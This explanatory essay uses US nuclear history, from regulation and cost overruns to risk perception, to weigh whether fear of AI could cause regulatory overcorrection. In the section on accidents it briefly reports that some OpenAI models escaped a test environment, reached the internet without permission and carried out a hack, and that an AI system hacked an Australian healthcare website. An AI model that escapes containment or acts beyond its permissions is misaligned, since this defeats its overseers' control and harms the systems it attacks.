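# Could fear of AI produce a nuclear-style overcorrection, and what would it cost?

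## How American nuclear power stalled, and what counts as overcorrection

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear power plants in the 1960s and early 1970s and then stopped. After 1978, no one in the country started building a new one for more than thirty years. Over roughly the same period, public alarm about radiation and accidents grew, safety rules multiplied, and construction costs rose severalfold. Many people who write about AI now cite this history as a warning that a frightened public can push a government into stifling a useful technology. Others think they misread the history, and that reactors would have been too expensive to compete anyway.

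### The boom, 1954 to 1973

Until 1954, the federal government held a near-monopoly on nuclear technology through the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). That year, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies own reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mostly to Cold War prestige, since nobody at the time foresaw an urgent need for the electricity. Congress also told the AEC to promote commercial reactors and to protect the public from them. These duties conflicted, and the agency slowly lost its credibility on safety as a result.

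Utilities were wary of the expense and held back until 1963, when General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. Under this "turnkey" contract the manufacturer paid for any overrun, and General Electric expected to lose money in order to start a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. But orders rose from four reactors in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up 49% of the generating capacity that utilities bought. Many of the new designs were for 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less.

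By about 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff had grown by half in five years, while its caseload had grown by about 600%. Walker and Wellock put the average wait for a construction permit at over 18 months, up from about a year, but *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) gives a 1970 figure of 37 months. Reactor orders dipped in 1969, but the AEC thought the dip was temporary and kept projecting about 150,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity for 1980. A survey of utilities described in Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* pointed to about 113,000. In 1971, a federal court required the agency to conduct full environmental reviews in the Calvert Cliffs case. Orders still recovered and reached a second peak in 1973.

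In March of that year the AEC forecast that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that applies the nuclear precedent to AI, notes that this figure was already lower than earlier forecasts and that the actual share has stayed near 20% since the late 1980s.

The capacity forecast missed by even more. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett, 1994) reports that in 1972 the AEC forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000 (a large reactor supplies about one). The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, counted 97.5. The industry reached more than a third of the share that officials had forecast, but less than an eighth of their lowest figure for capacity. The difference suggests that the AEC expected too much of reactors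 and also expected Americans to use far more electricity than they did.

### The stop, and the return of demand

Demand for electricity grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, fast enough to double in under nine years. Growth then slowed to 2.9% a year over the next two decades, which raised the doubling time to about 24 years. Utilities that had planned for the faster growth had ordered more plants than they needed. Lenders were also setting tougher terms by 1974, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. General Electric and Westinghouse took 115 reactor orders between 1970 and 1974 but only 13 between 1975 and 1978, a collapse that The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* attributes mainly to utilities discovering what the plants really cost. Utilities placed the last order of that era in 1978, and they never finished any reactor ordered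 after 1973.

All of this happened before 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, so the accident cannot explain why orders stopped. It is much more relevant to what happened to plants already under way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety duties in 1975, issued no new operating licences until February 1980 and tightened its requirements. Utilities cancelled 67 planned projects between 1979 and 1988. Those that continued waited a long time. At the Beaver Valley plant, the first unit took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence (1970 to 1976), and the second took thirteen (1974 to 1987).

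A revival began in the 2000s. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but recession and cheap shale gas undid most of the plans. Builders started four and finished two, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. They are the only American reactors that anyone has both begun and completed since the 1970s. (A third recent arrival, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in 2016, but its construction had started in 1973.)

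The United States now has 94 working reactors, which average more than 40 years old and supply about 19% of its electricity. Electricity demand is climbing again, partly because of the data centres that run AI systems. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* cites planned data-centre growth that would add about 80 gigawatts of peak demand by 2030. Owners are working to reopen closed plants, including a unit at the Three Mile Island site, and the federal government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050.

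### How a reactor gets its licence, and who pays

From 1954 a company needed two approvals to build and run a nuclear plant. The first was a construction permit, which the AEC would grant on "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, without seeing a final design. Once the plant was built, the company applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC chose this arrangement because it let building start while engineers were still working on open safety questions. It also meant that regulators could ask for changes to parts of the plant that were already built. A new safety requirement applied to a plant already licensed or under construction is called a backfit. The NRC later added a route that combines the two approvals in one licence, and the Vogtle builders used it. In March 2026 the NRC issued rules for a third route, designed with new reactor types in mind.

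Financing matters more for a reactor than for most power plants because so much of the money is spent before the plant earns any. Gielecki and Hewlett put capital costs at 60 to 70% of the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a nuclear plant. A utility would borrow, build for years, and then recover its spending through customers' bills at rates set by a state commission. For a long time recovery was close to certain, so customers carried most of the risk. By the early 1990s utilities could no longer count on recovering their costs, and they had become reluctant to commit to projects that took so long to build.

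Analysts compare plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest during construction. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $1 billion, and its owner spends the money evenly and borrows at 10%. The total comes to about $1.3 billion if construction takes five years and about $1.7 billion if it takes ten. A delay can therefore ruin a project without changing its overnight cost, and a rise in overnight cost must come from something other than interest. It often comes from indirect costs, which are construction spending on engineering, supervision, administration and testing rather than on materials, equipment and the labour that installs them. Indirect costs include much of the work of satisfying a regulator, as Pielke explains in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, but poor management can raise them too.

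### How low should a radiation dose be?

Regulators cap the radiation that workers and the public may receive. In 1961 the AEC set the cap for workers at an average of 5 rem a year (the rem is a unit of biological effect) and the cap for individual members of the public at a tenth of that. Since the 1970s operators have also had to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they are already below the caps.

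ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level. Under this model, one rem to each of 100 people should cause as many cancers as a hundredth of a rem to each of 10,000, because both total 100 "person-rem". Every further reduction does some good, so the only limit on how far an operator must go is the word "reasonably". Experts disagree about whether the model holds at low doses, and the question is hard to settle because it is difficult to separate the few cancers that such doses might cause from all the others (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

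In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed deleting ALARA from its regulations while keeping the dose limits. According to the National Law Review, the commission argues that the principle has led to inconsistent enforcement and to spending without meaningful safety benefit. Pappas warns that the change could expose people living near nuclear facilities to higher doses. In late August the commission was still preparing the change, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

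According to the American Institute of Physics, the proposal offers $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable ceiling on the cost of preventing exposure. A $1 million shield that spares 50 workers a tenth of a rem each per year for 20 years would prevent 100 person-rem at $10,000 each, which is over the ceiling. At $500,000, the same shield would cost $5,000 per person-rem and pass. This kind of ceiling is useful well beyond radiation.

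### What overcorrection means

Overcorrection is caution carried past the point where a further step costs more than the harm it prevents. The $1 million shield is a small example, if one accepts the ceiling. Let C(s) be the cost of caution at strictness s, including forgone benefits, and let H(s) be the harm still expected at that strictness. Tightening a rule is worthwhile as long as H falls by more than C rises. The best level is where the two changes are equal, and anything stricter is overcorrection.

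Because the definition concerns the next step, the total cost of a set of rules cannot show whether it is an overcorrection. The rules may save far more than they cost overall, yet include a last few requirements that are not worth having. The definition also uses expected harm, judged on what people could have known at the time. In the late 1960s the AEC had very little experimental evidence that the emergency cooling systems of large reactors would work, so a precaution adopted then may have been sensible even if it looks wasteful now.

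Three other things are easy to confuse with overcorrection. One is public backlash. In 1963 and 1964, residents campaigned against a reactor planned for Bodega Bay, California, and helped stop it. They may well have been frightened, but the site was close to the San Andreas fault, and refusing to build there could easily have been worth losing one plant.

A very expensive rule can also be worth its cost. The average American nuclear plant employed 150 people in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990, and Gielecki and Hewlett attribute much of the rise to safety requirements. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from 7.4 per reactor in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. The new staff may not have caused that drop, and fewer shutdowns do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Still, anyone who calls the hiring an overcorrection has to account for the value of any safety it added.

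Overcorrection is hardest to distinguish from a technology's failure in the market. The turnkey contracts had hidden the true price of a reactor, and the plants that builders began in 1966 and 1967 ended up at an average overnight cost of $623 per kilowatt (in 1982 dollars), against a first estimate of $298. Those projects started more than a decade before Three Mile Island. If utilities would have stopped ordering reactors even under the rules of 1967, then caution did not stop the country from building them. This is hard to establish because the true prices emerged, demand slowed and the rules tightened within the same few years, and stricter rules could themselves raise the price.

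### The four links in the nuclear warning

For the nuclear story to serve as a warning about fear, four claims have to hold:

1. Public fear of nuclear power was out of proportion to the danger.
2. That fear produced the safety rules.
3. The rules produced the rise in costs that stopped construction.
4. The country lost more by the halt than it gained in safety.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) comes close to blaming excessive fear for the losses from America's stalled nuclear industry. It describes a "disproportionate fear of radioactivity" and attributes the rise in costs to increasingly strict regulation. It puts the American loss at tens of billions of dollars a year, along with thousands or tens of thousands of early deaths, mostly from the air pollution of the fossil fuels burned instead. But it is openly unsure why the rules tightened. It suggests that activists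 may have meant to slow the industry down, or that the NRC may have had no incentive to see plants built.

That uncertainty matters because any of the four claims could be wrong on its own, and the lesson depends on which one is. If engineers and judges tightened the rules for reasons other than public fear, a calmer public would not have stopped them. If costs rose mainly because of bad estimates and oversized designs, lighter rules would not have saved the industry. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together only about 24%. In practice, each claim is a matter of degree, and fear might explain some of the rules and the rules some of the cost.

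The country could also have overcorrected without much fear. A regulator that is held responsible for every accident, but not for plants that never get built, has reason to keep adding requirements even when the public is calm. If that is what happened, the lesson is about how governments design their regulators, and reassuring the public would do little to prevent another overcorrection.

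## Four views of what the nuclear precedent means for AI

People who apply this history to AI disagree about which of the four claims hold, so they draw different lessons from it. Some think exaggerated fear ruined a good technology and could ruin another. Others think reactors were simply a poor investment. A third group expects an AI accident to trigger the overcorrection and wants precautions now to prevent such an accident. A fourth group thinks AI could be halted for a long time and that society would manage well enough without it.

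### Fear made reactors unaffordable and could do the same to AI

Jack Devanney, an engineer, blamed regulation for the failure of nuclear power in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), and Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, brought the argument to a wider audience in a 2021 review. Much of the argument concerns ALARA, the rule that radiation doses must be as low as is reasonably achievable. Devanney argues that a plant that makes more money can reasonably afford to lower doses further, so any saving in the cost of a reactor becomes a reason to require more protection, and nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors. The rule makes sense only if very small doses are dangerous, and he thinks they are not.

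Ted Nordhaus argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that the cost of American nuclear plants jumped twice, each time after a major revision of the rules. Licensing stopped after the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971 while the AEC rewrote its standards, and it stopped again after Three Mile Island. Plants under construction during the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, though researchers dispute how much of the increase the new rules caused. Nordhaus thinks two sudden steps fit the American record better than the regulatory ratchet many writers describe, in which rules accumulate slowly because officials add them after alarms and seldom remove them.

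On this account, the paperwork matters less than the kind of reactor the rules produced. The EPR, a recent French design, has two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems, and it needs roughly twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. Nordhaus believes such equipment added very little safety, because reactors were already safe. Three Mile Island had none of the safeguards that regulators required after the accident, and the two million people nearby received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray. He accepts that inflation and a lack of standard designs also raised costs, and that utilities had little reason to resist the increases.

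Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera, gives a similar warning about AI. He wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that exaggerated fears of AI "cause real harm". In an April 2026 post, he accused an "anti-AI coalition" of looking for any argument that would slow AI down, although he said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction. gu-log's commentary on that post, *Andrew Ng Dissects the 'Anti-AI Coalition'* (2026), has a section titled "The Nuclear Lesson", subtitled "The Cost of Fear Is Measured in Lives".

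Ng's fullest statement on overregulation, a letter titled *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), uses hair braiding as its example rather than reactors. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before a person may braid hair for money, because a careless stylist could spread lice or infection. Ng says he would rather have no rules for hair braiding than these, and he advises governments that doubt their own judgement about AI to hold back. But he does not oppose every rule. He wrote the letter after the White House issued an executive order on frontier models (the most capable AI models in existence at a given time). The order asks companies to share models with the government voluntarily, and Ng called it a reasonable compromise. Anthropic's Mythos model had become very good at finding flaws in software, and he thought attackers might exploit those flaws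 before defenders could fix them.

Ng also has his own explanation for the fear. According to baeke.info (2026), he said that a handful of large AI companies exaggerate the risks because regulation would protect them from competitors who give comparable models away, and that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has "no basis in fact". General Electric and Westinghouse had the opposite incentive, because they were trying to sell reactors and frightening people would have lost them orders. If Ng is right, lobbying could lead to excessive AI rules even if the public stays calm.

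### Reactors failed on cost, so they are a poor guide to AI rules

Thomas and Nate Hochman wrote in The New Atlantis in 2022 that public opposition gets too much of the blame for nuclear power's decline, which they call "chiefly a story of unfavorable economics and poor regulation". Manufacturers set their turnkey prices assuming that reactors would get cheaper as they built more. When that didn't happen, they switched to "cost-plus" contracts, which made the utilities pay for any overrun. The utilities had taken the turnkey prices as genuine, and only began to realise their mistake in the early 1970s.

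Most technologies get cheaper with practice. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by 99.6% between 1976 and 2019. Reactors got more expensive, even in France, where one state utility built them under stable and favourable rules. French construction costs per unit of capacity rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1974 and 1990. Arnulf Grübler, an Austrian researcher whom the Hochmans quote, attributes part of the increase to the utility's gradual move away from standard designs. Since French costs rose this much under favourable rules, hostile regulation cannot be the only explanation for the American increase.

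People who hold this view also often cite Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey, who study energy costs. In *The Atlantic*, the journalist Rogé Karma used a 2013 paper of theirs to show that costs were rising before Three Mile Island, and concluded that excessive regulation had not "single-handedly ruined" the industry. Nordhaus replies that rules were also tightening before the accident.

DIW Berlin, a German economic research institute, makes the economic case more broadly. It considers nuclear power uncompetitive even before counting the cost of dismantling plants and storing waste, and it dates the worldwide decline in new construction to 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, a history essay in Origins, gives protests and accidents part of the blame, both in the United States and abroad, but adds that the American industry "never solved its own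 technological and economic problems".

If these writers are right, the nuclear precedent is weak evidence about AI rules. A literal repeat would be strange. Governments would change the rules while companies were training their models, forcing them to stop and start again. The delays would make AI more expensive than the workers it might replace. Engineers would then leave the field, and after some years nobody would know how to build a large model at a reasonable price. The claim that regulators killed nuclear power and could kill AI leaves out the steps that made reactors so vulnerable. Even *Why aren't we relying on nuclear power?* (2025), a sympathetic Clearer Thinking podcast interview with the nuclear campaigner Isabelle Boemeke, covers standardisation, permitting and the role of markets as well as fear.

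The economic view does not free regulators of blame, however. The Hochmans quote Josiah Neeley of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who said of the NRC that "if another nuclear plant never comes online, they're fine with that". They also describe how NuScale, a company developing small reactors, had to apply for 17 exemptions from rules written for older designs. By 2022 the estimated cost of NuScale's first project had risen from $3 billion to $6 billion. Critics of regulation and critics of nuclear economics could both cite NuScale as an example.

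### An accident would bring the overcorrection

The best-known version of this argument is *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Just Security published it in full in March 2025. In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power, but by 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. The essay argues that an AI disaster could turn public opinion in a similar way, because most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI. Hackers might exploit hidden flaws in AI-written code, or an AI system might help someone make a biological weapon. A frightened public would then support rules that did far more damage to the industry than early precautions would have.

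The essay proposes modest precautions. Just Security published it when the government was reportedly planning to dismantle its AI Safety Institute, and much of it urges the government to keep the institute's experts. It also calls for tests of the most advanced models, a central register of AI incidents and an agreed plan for emergencies. It rejects "heavy-handed regulations" as firmly as Ng does. The two sides disagree mainly about what would cause such regulations. Ng expects lobbyists to win them by spreading fictional fears, while CNAS expects them to follow a real disaster.

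Events have made the argument more pressing since March 2025, when the essay could say that AI had not yet caused significant and widespread harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained access to the internet without permission and carried out a hack. CNAS called the incident a "warning shot". In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj cites an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. He describes AI companies as "hostages of one another", since one company's recklessness can push others to follow and a serious accident could damage them all. He wants them to regulate themselves, as he thinks the nuclear industry managed to do, rather than wait for governments.

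Others want much stricter precautions. A former safety lead at OpenAI said that releases of frontier models should involve "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Nordhaus blames layers of redundancy for making the EPR so expensive.

How strict the rules should be depends on more than the fear of a backlash. Suppose a backlash would cost AI companies $1 trillion. A rule that cut the chance of one from 3% to 2% would be worth up to $10 billion to them, and a more expensive rule would need another justification, such as preventing harm to accident victims. The value of early precautions to the industry therefore depends on how strongly accidents affect a technology.

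### Where the 90% figure comes from

Just Security links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and reports that after Chernobyl countries were "more than 90 percent less likely" to build nuclear plants. Both figures probably come from work by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, although the abstract of his paper *Splitting Atoms* contains no percentages that would confirm this. *Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann 2011) analysed reactor construction in 123 countries between 1965 and 2000, and found that major accidents substantially reduce the probability that a country builds reactors.

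If the figure does come from this research, it describes the chance that a country starts building a reactor, not the number of reactors in the world. A 10% chance would fall to below 1%. Countries with large nuclear programmes could still keep building, and Fuhrmann found the biggest effects in democracies and in countries that had not invested in nuclear power before. A month after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Fuhrmann warned in *Nuclear Inertia* (2011) that it might be too early to expect a substantial fall in nuclear development.

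Another study supports the claim about Chernobyl but not the one about Three Mile Island. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, examined reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl reduced this capacity worldwide, though the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years, and that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect. Csereklyei reports that Fuhrmann found a significant effect for both accidents, so the difference may come from what each measured. But she notes that construction starts had fallen sharply around the world from 1977, two years before Three Mile Island, so someone comparing the years before and after the accident could easily attribute part of that decline to it.

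Even after Chernobyl, safety fears may not have been the only reason nuclear growth slowed. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, a working paper, finds that growth slowed mainly because construction took longer in democracies, and that it slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. The paper takes this as evidence that energy companies with a stake in the outcome influenced governments. The delays also kept older, less safe plants running longer.

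This evidence gives CNAS good reason to fear an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. It gives much less reason to fear one like Three Mile Island, which harmed few people if any. US orders for new reactors had nearly stopped before that accident happened.

### A halt is possible, and society would cope

Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from October 2023, disputes the view that stopping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would lead to disaster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in 2022 that either people make AGI go well or "we wait for the asteroid to hit". The blogger Scott Alexander saw a more than 50% chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century if AGI never arrives. Nora Belrose thought a global government strong enough to ban AI could become a permanent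 tyranny, and Matthew Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state.

Heninger argues that the United States carried on after regulation made nuclear reactors uneconomic. Someone told in 1978 that no new American nuclear plant would be built until 2023 might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war or an economic collapse. Heninger accepts that economic growth was probably slower without new plants, and he had earlier tried to estimate the losses, but other industries continued to advance. He thinks people in the San Francisco Bay Area overrate AI, as people in Detroit in 1950 would have overrated cars. The whole information sector accounts for only about 5.5% of the American economy.

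Heninger then argues that rules in one country can slow a technology everywhere. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not re-form in another country. Countries that still build reactors rely on types that engineers developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, is modeled on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. He adds that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread, since other countries can copy a technology once it exists.

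His other examples include geoengineering, where opposition has prevented even research, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. One researcher in China edited human genes and was later arrested. Heninger admits that some cases are less encouraging. The Soviet Union, for example, signed treaties against developing biological weapons and kept developing them.

AI might be harder to stop, because researchers can work remotely, software is easy to copy and the economic rewards could be enormous. Heninger replies that governments can prosecute people according to where they live or work, and that most proposals for regulation target the hardware. At several stages of the hardware supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A common fear is that better algorithms will eventually let anyone build AGI on a home computer, but he expects progress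 on algorithms to slow dramatically once money and talent leave the field. He adds that politicians have heard big promises about many technologies and have no way to know that the ones about AI's economic rewards are true.

Most of Heninger's evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years, which he considers useful for thinking about a century but not about a thousand years. Barnett had accepted that existing institutions might manage a 50-year pause. For a much longer pause, Heninger doubts that a police state would last better than ordinary rules, because each new generation would have to be persuaded to keep either one.

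Alexander gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. Heninger thinks the dangers of a future without AI are far below 50%, so he thinks it would be a mistake to accept a 20% risk to escape them. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from biological threats and 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids. Alexander also wrote that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well, and he was not arguing for a race.

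Heninger tells almost the same history as Devanney and Crawford, in which regulation stopped nuclear construction, but he finds the result reassuring because life went on. However, Americans could burn coal and gas instead of using nuclear electricity, so their continued prosperity does not show how people would fare without benefits that have no substitute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, has argued that a long delay to advanced AI could deprive many people now alive of the chance of a much longer life. Heninger's list also consists mostly of technologies that stopped, so it shows that a halt can happen but not how often. He acknowledges that effective bans take a concerted effort.

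### How scholars use the comparison

Academic work on AI draws on a different part of nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear past, and sorts them by the problem they address. Most of the problems concern weapons or diplomacy. Some works study the first years of atomic research and the early attempts to control the bomb. Others cover rivalry between great powers, or discuss whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

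Only the works on domestic safety regulation deal with the questions that Nordhaus and CNAS raise, and Hatz describes this group as "quite optimistic". Many commentators regard the NRC as a warning, but this group treats it mainly as a possible model for an AI regulator. Several of its authors recommend that developers prove in advance that certain risks stay below a set limit, and that companies report accidents and near misses. None of the lessons that Hatz reports from this group concerns the price of reactors or the halt in construction. This may be partly because her listed search terms include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing about costs.

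Hatz also defends the analogy against the complaint that AI and nuclear technology are too different. She finds that scholars use it in ways that do not require a close match. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, revive ambitious proposals that would otherwise sound naive, and learn from failures. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. Differences can be instructive too. Inspectors can track uranium more easily than software, which is one reason to doubt that a copy of the IAEA would work for AI.

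By the same reasoning, the precedent would still be useful if the economic explanation of nuclear decline were right, because people could identify which features of reactors made them vulnerable to delay and check whether AI shares them. But the history of nuclear technology happened only once, as several of the surveyed works acknowledge. Any lesson drawn from it depends on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if one thing had been different.

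### The questions in dispute

The four views are not complete rivals. Someone could agree with Nordhaus about reactors and with CNAS about AI accidents, or could accept Heninger's forecast and dread it. Much of the disagreement comes down to these questions of fact:

1. Did public fear produce the nuclear safety rules, or would officials have tightened them anyway?
2. How much of the rise in reactor costs came from the rules? Nordhaus attributes a large part of it to them, while the Hochmans put more weight on false prices and the complexity of the plants.
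3. What did the United States lose by building so few reactors, and how much harm did its caution prevent?
4. Does AI frighten people as nuclear power did, and would an accident turn that fear into law? CNAS's case for early precautions depends heavily on the answer.
5. Could governments stop AI if they tried? Heninger thinks the small number of hardware suppliers makes it feasible, but Barnett doubts that an indefinite pause could last without a police state.
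6. How much would a halt cost? Heninger expects an ordinary future of slow improvement, and Alexander thinks a future without AI would probably end in disaster.

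## How dread and social amplification enlarge a risk

The first claim in the nuclear warning is that the public feared reactors more than the danger justified. Psychologists began studying such gaps between fear and danger in the 1970s, and found that people usually judge a risk by more than the number of deaths it causes. Other researchers later studied how an accident that injures almost nobody can alarm an entire country, using Three Mile Island as one of their main examples.

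### Why some hazards frighten people more than others

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used the risks people already took to estimate how much risk they would accept. He assumed that a society reaches an acceptable balance of risks and benefits through experience, so accident records and economic data should reveal its preferences. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as hunting, as from those they cannot easily avoid, such as electricity supply. He also found that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

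Other writers often repeated these figures without Starr's caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked his data and found that the results depended heavily on his assumptions. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed one of them arbitrarily because it was for natural hazards, which have no benefit to measure. Without that point, involuntary risk grew with about the sixth power of the benefit. Voluntary risk grew with about the square. The two curves also crossed, so there was no fixed ratio of 1,000 between them. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affect what people will accept, but they doubted that anyone could derive a simple formula from historical data.

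Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants rated how risky each one was and others rated how beneficial, giving the lowest item a 10 and scaling the rest against it. They all then judged how much safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, and placed it on nine seven-point scales:

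- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- how soon it does harm
- how well the people exposed to it understand it
- how well scientists understand it
- how far skill or care can avert it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people have learned to live with it or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Many of these ratings were correlated. A hazard that seemed new, for example, usually also seemed poorly understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie such correlations, and found that two dimensions, which they later called unknown risk and dread risk, captured 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Unknown risk is the degree to which a hazard feels new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Dread risk is the degree to which it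 feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on people who did not choose it.

Nuclear power scored very high on both dimensions. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* compared how different groups ranked the 30 items by overall risk. League members and students put nuclear power first, while a panel of professional risk assessors put it 20th. The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year.

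Much of the disagreement between the lay groups and the professionals was about what the word "risk" should cover, rather than about the facts. League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than any other item on the list, but they still ranked it as the riskiest. Many of them thought a disastrous year could bring more than 10,000 deaths. The professionals gave nuclear power much the same scores as everyone else on the nine scales. They agreed that its risks were involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, but did not treat those qualities as part of how risky it was.

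Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of the 30 risks had changed little. Participants still rated nuclear power the most dreaded item, the hardest to control and the most likely to be fatal when something went wrong, but it had dropped from the extreme to tenth place on unknown risk. Lack of control, which was mainly part of the unknown-risk dimension in 1978, was now part of the dread dimension, as it had been in some studies from the 1980s. Both samples were too small for a statistical comparison, but the pattern suggests that people can get used to a technology without dreading it any less.

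The replication also weakens the evidence for a link between fear and demands for protection. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between perceived risk and the reduction people wanted. Participants rated handguns riskiest, yet on average they considered the current risk from handguns about acceptable. They rated nuclear power second and wanted it to be about two and a half times safer.

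### How alarm spreads

Dread helps to explain why people find reactors frightening, but it does not explain why a particular accident causes an uproar. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, proposed a framework for this. Social amplification of risk is the process by which media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink the public response to a hazard, with effects far from the original event. It works in roughly five steps:

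1. An event occurs, such as an accident, a leak or a report of contamination.
2. Information about the event goes out as signals. These carry facts and conclusions, and often symbols as well, such as the mushroom cloud in the case of nuclear energy.
3. Scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends act as "amplification stations". Each takes in part of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a new version.
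4. People change their behaviour. They may protest, stop buying a product or demand new rules.
5. These responses have effects of their own, which spread like ripples from the victims to the company, then to the rest of its industry and sometimes to other technologies. People react to those effects in turn, and the process can start again.

In one of their examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it destroyed. Rival French cheesemakers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it.

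The people and institutions that pass on information about a risk can also make it seem smaller. In the 1980s the public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without a seat belt, although both were well-documented dangers. Kasperson and colleagues expected heavy coverage, public disagreement among experts and dramatic reports to increase alarm. They thought heavy coverage could frighten people even if it was balanced, because reassuring people is harder than scaring them.

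They also stressed an event's signal value, meaning what it suggests about future dangers. A train crash may kill many people without changing anyone's opinion of railways, because the system is familiar. A small reactor accident may cause much more concern if people take it as a sign that nobody fully understands or controls the technology.

Reacting to signal value can be reasonable. Suppose someone is 90% sure that reactors melt down once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate is once in 1,000. If a meltdown happens within the first 400 reactor-years, that person should raise the chance of the worse rate to about 65%, even if nobody was hurt. But the accident at Three Mile Island was also somewhat reassuring, because very little radioactivity left the site even though the core partly melted.

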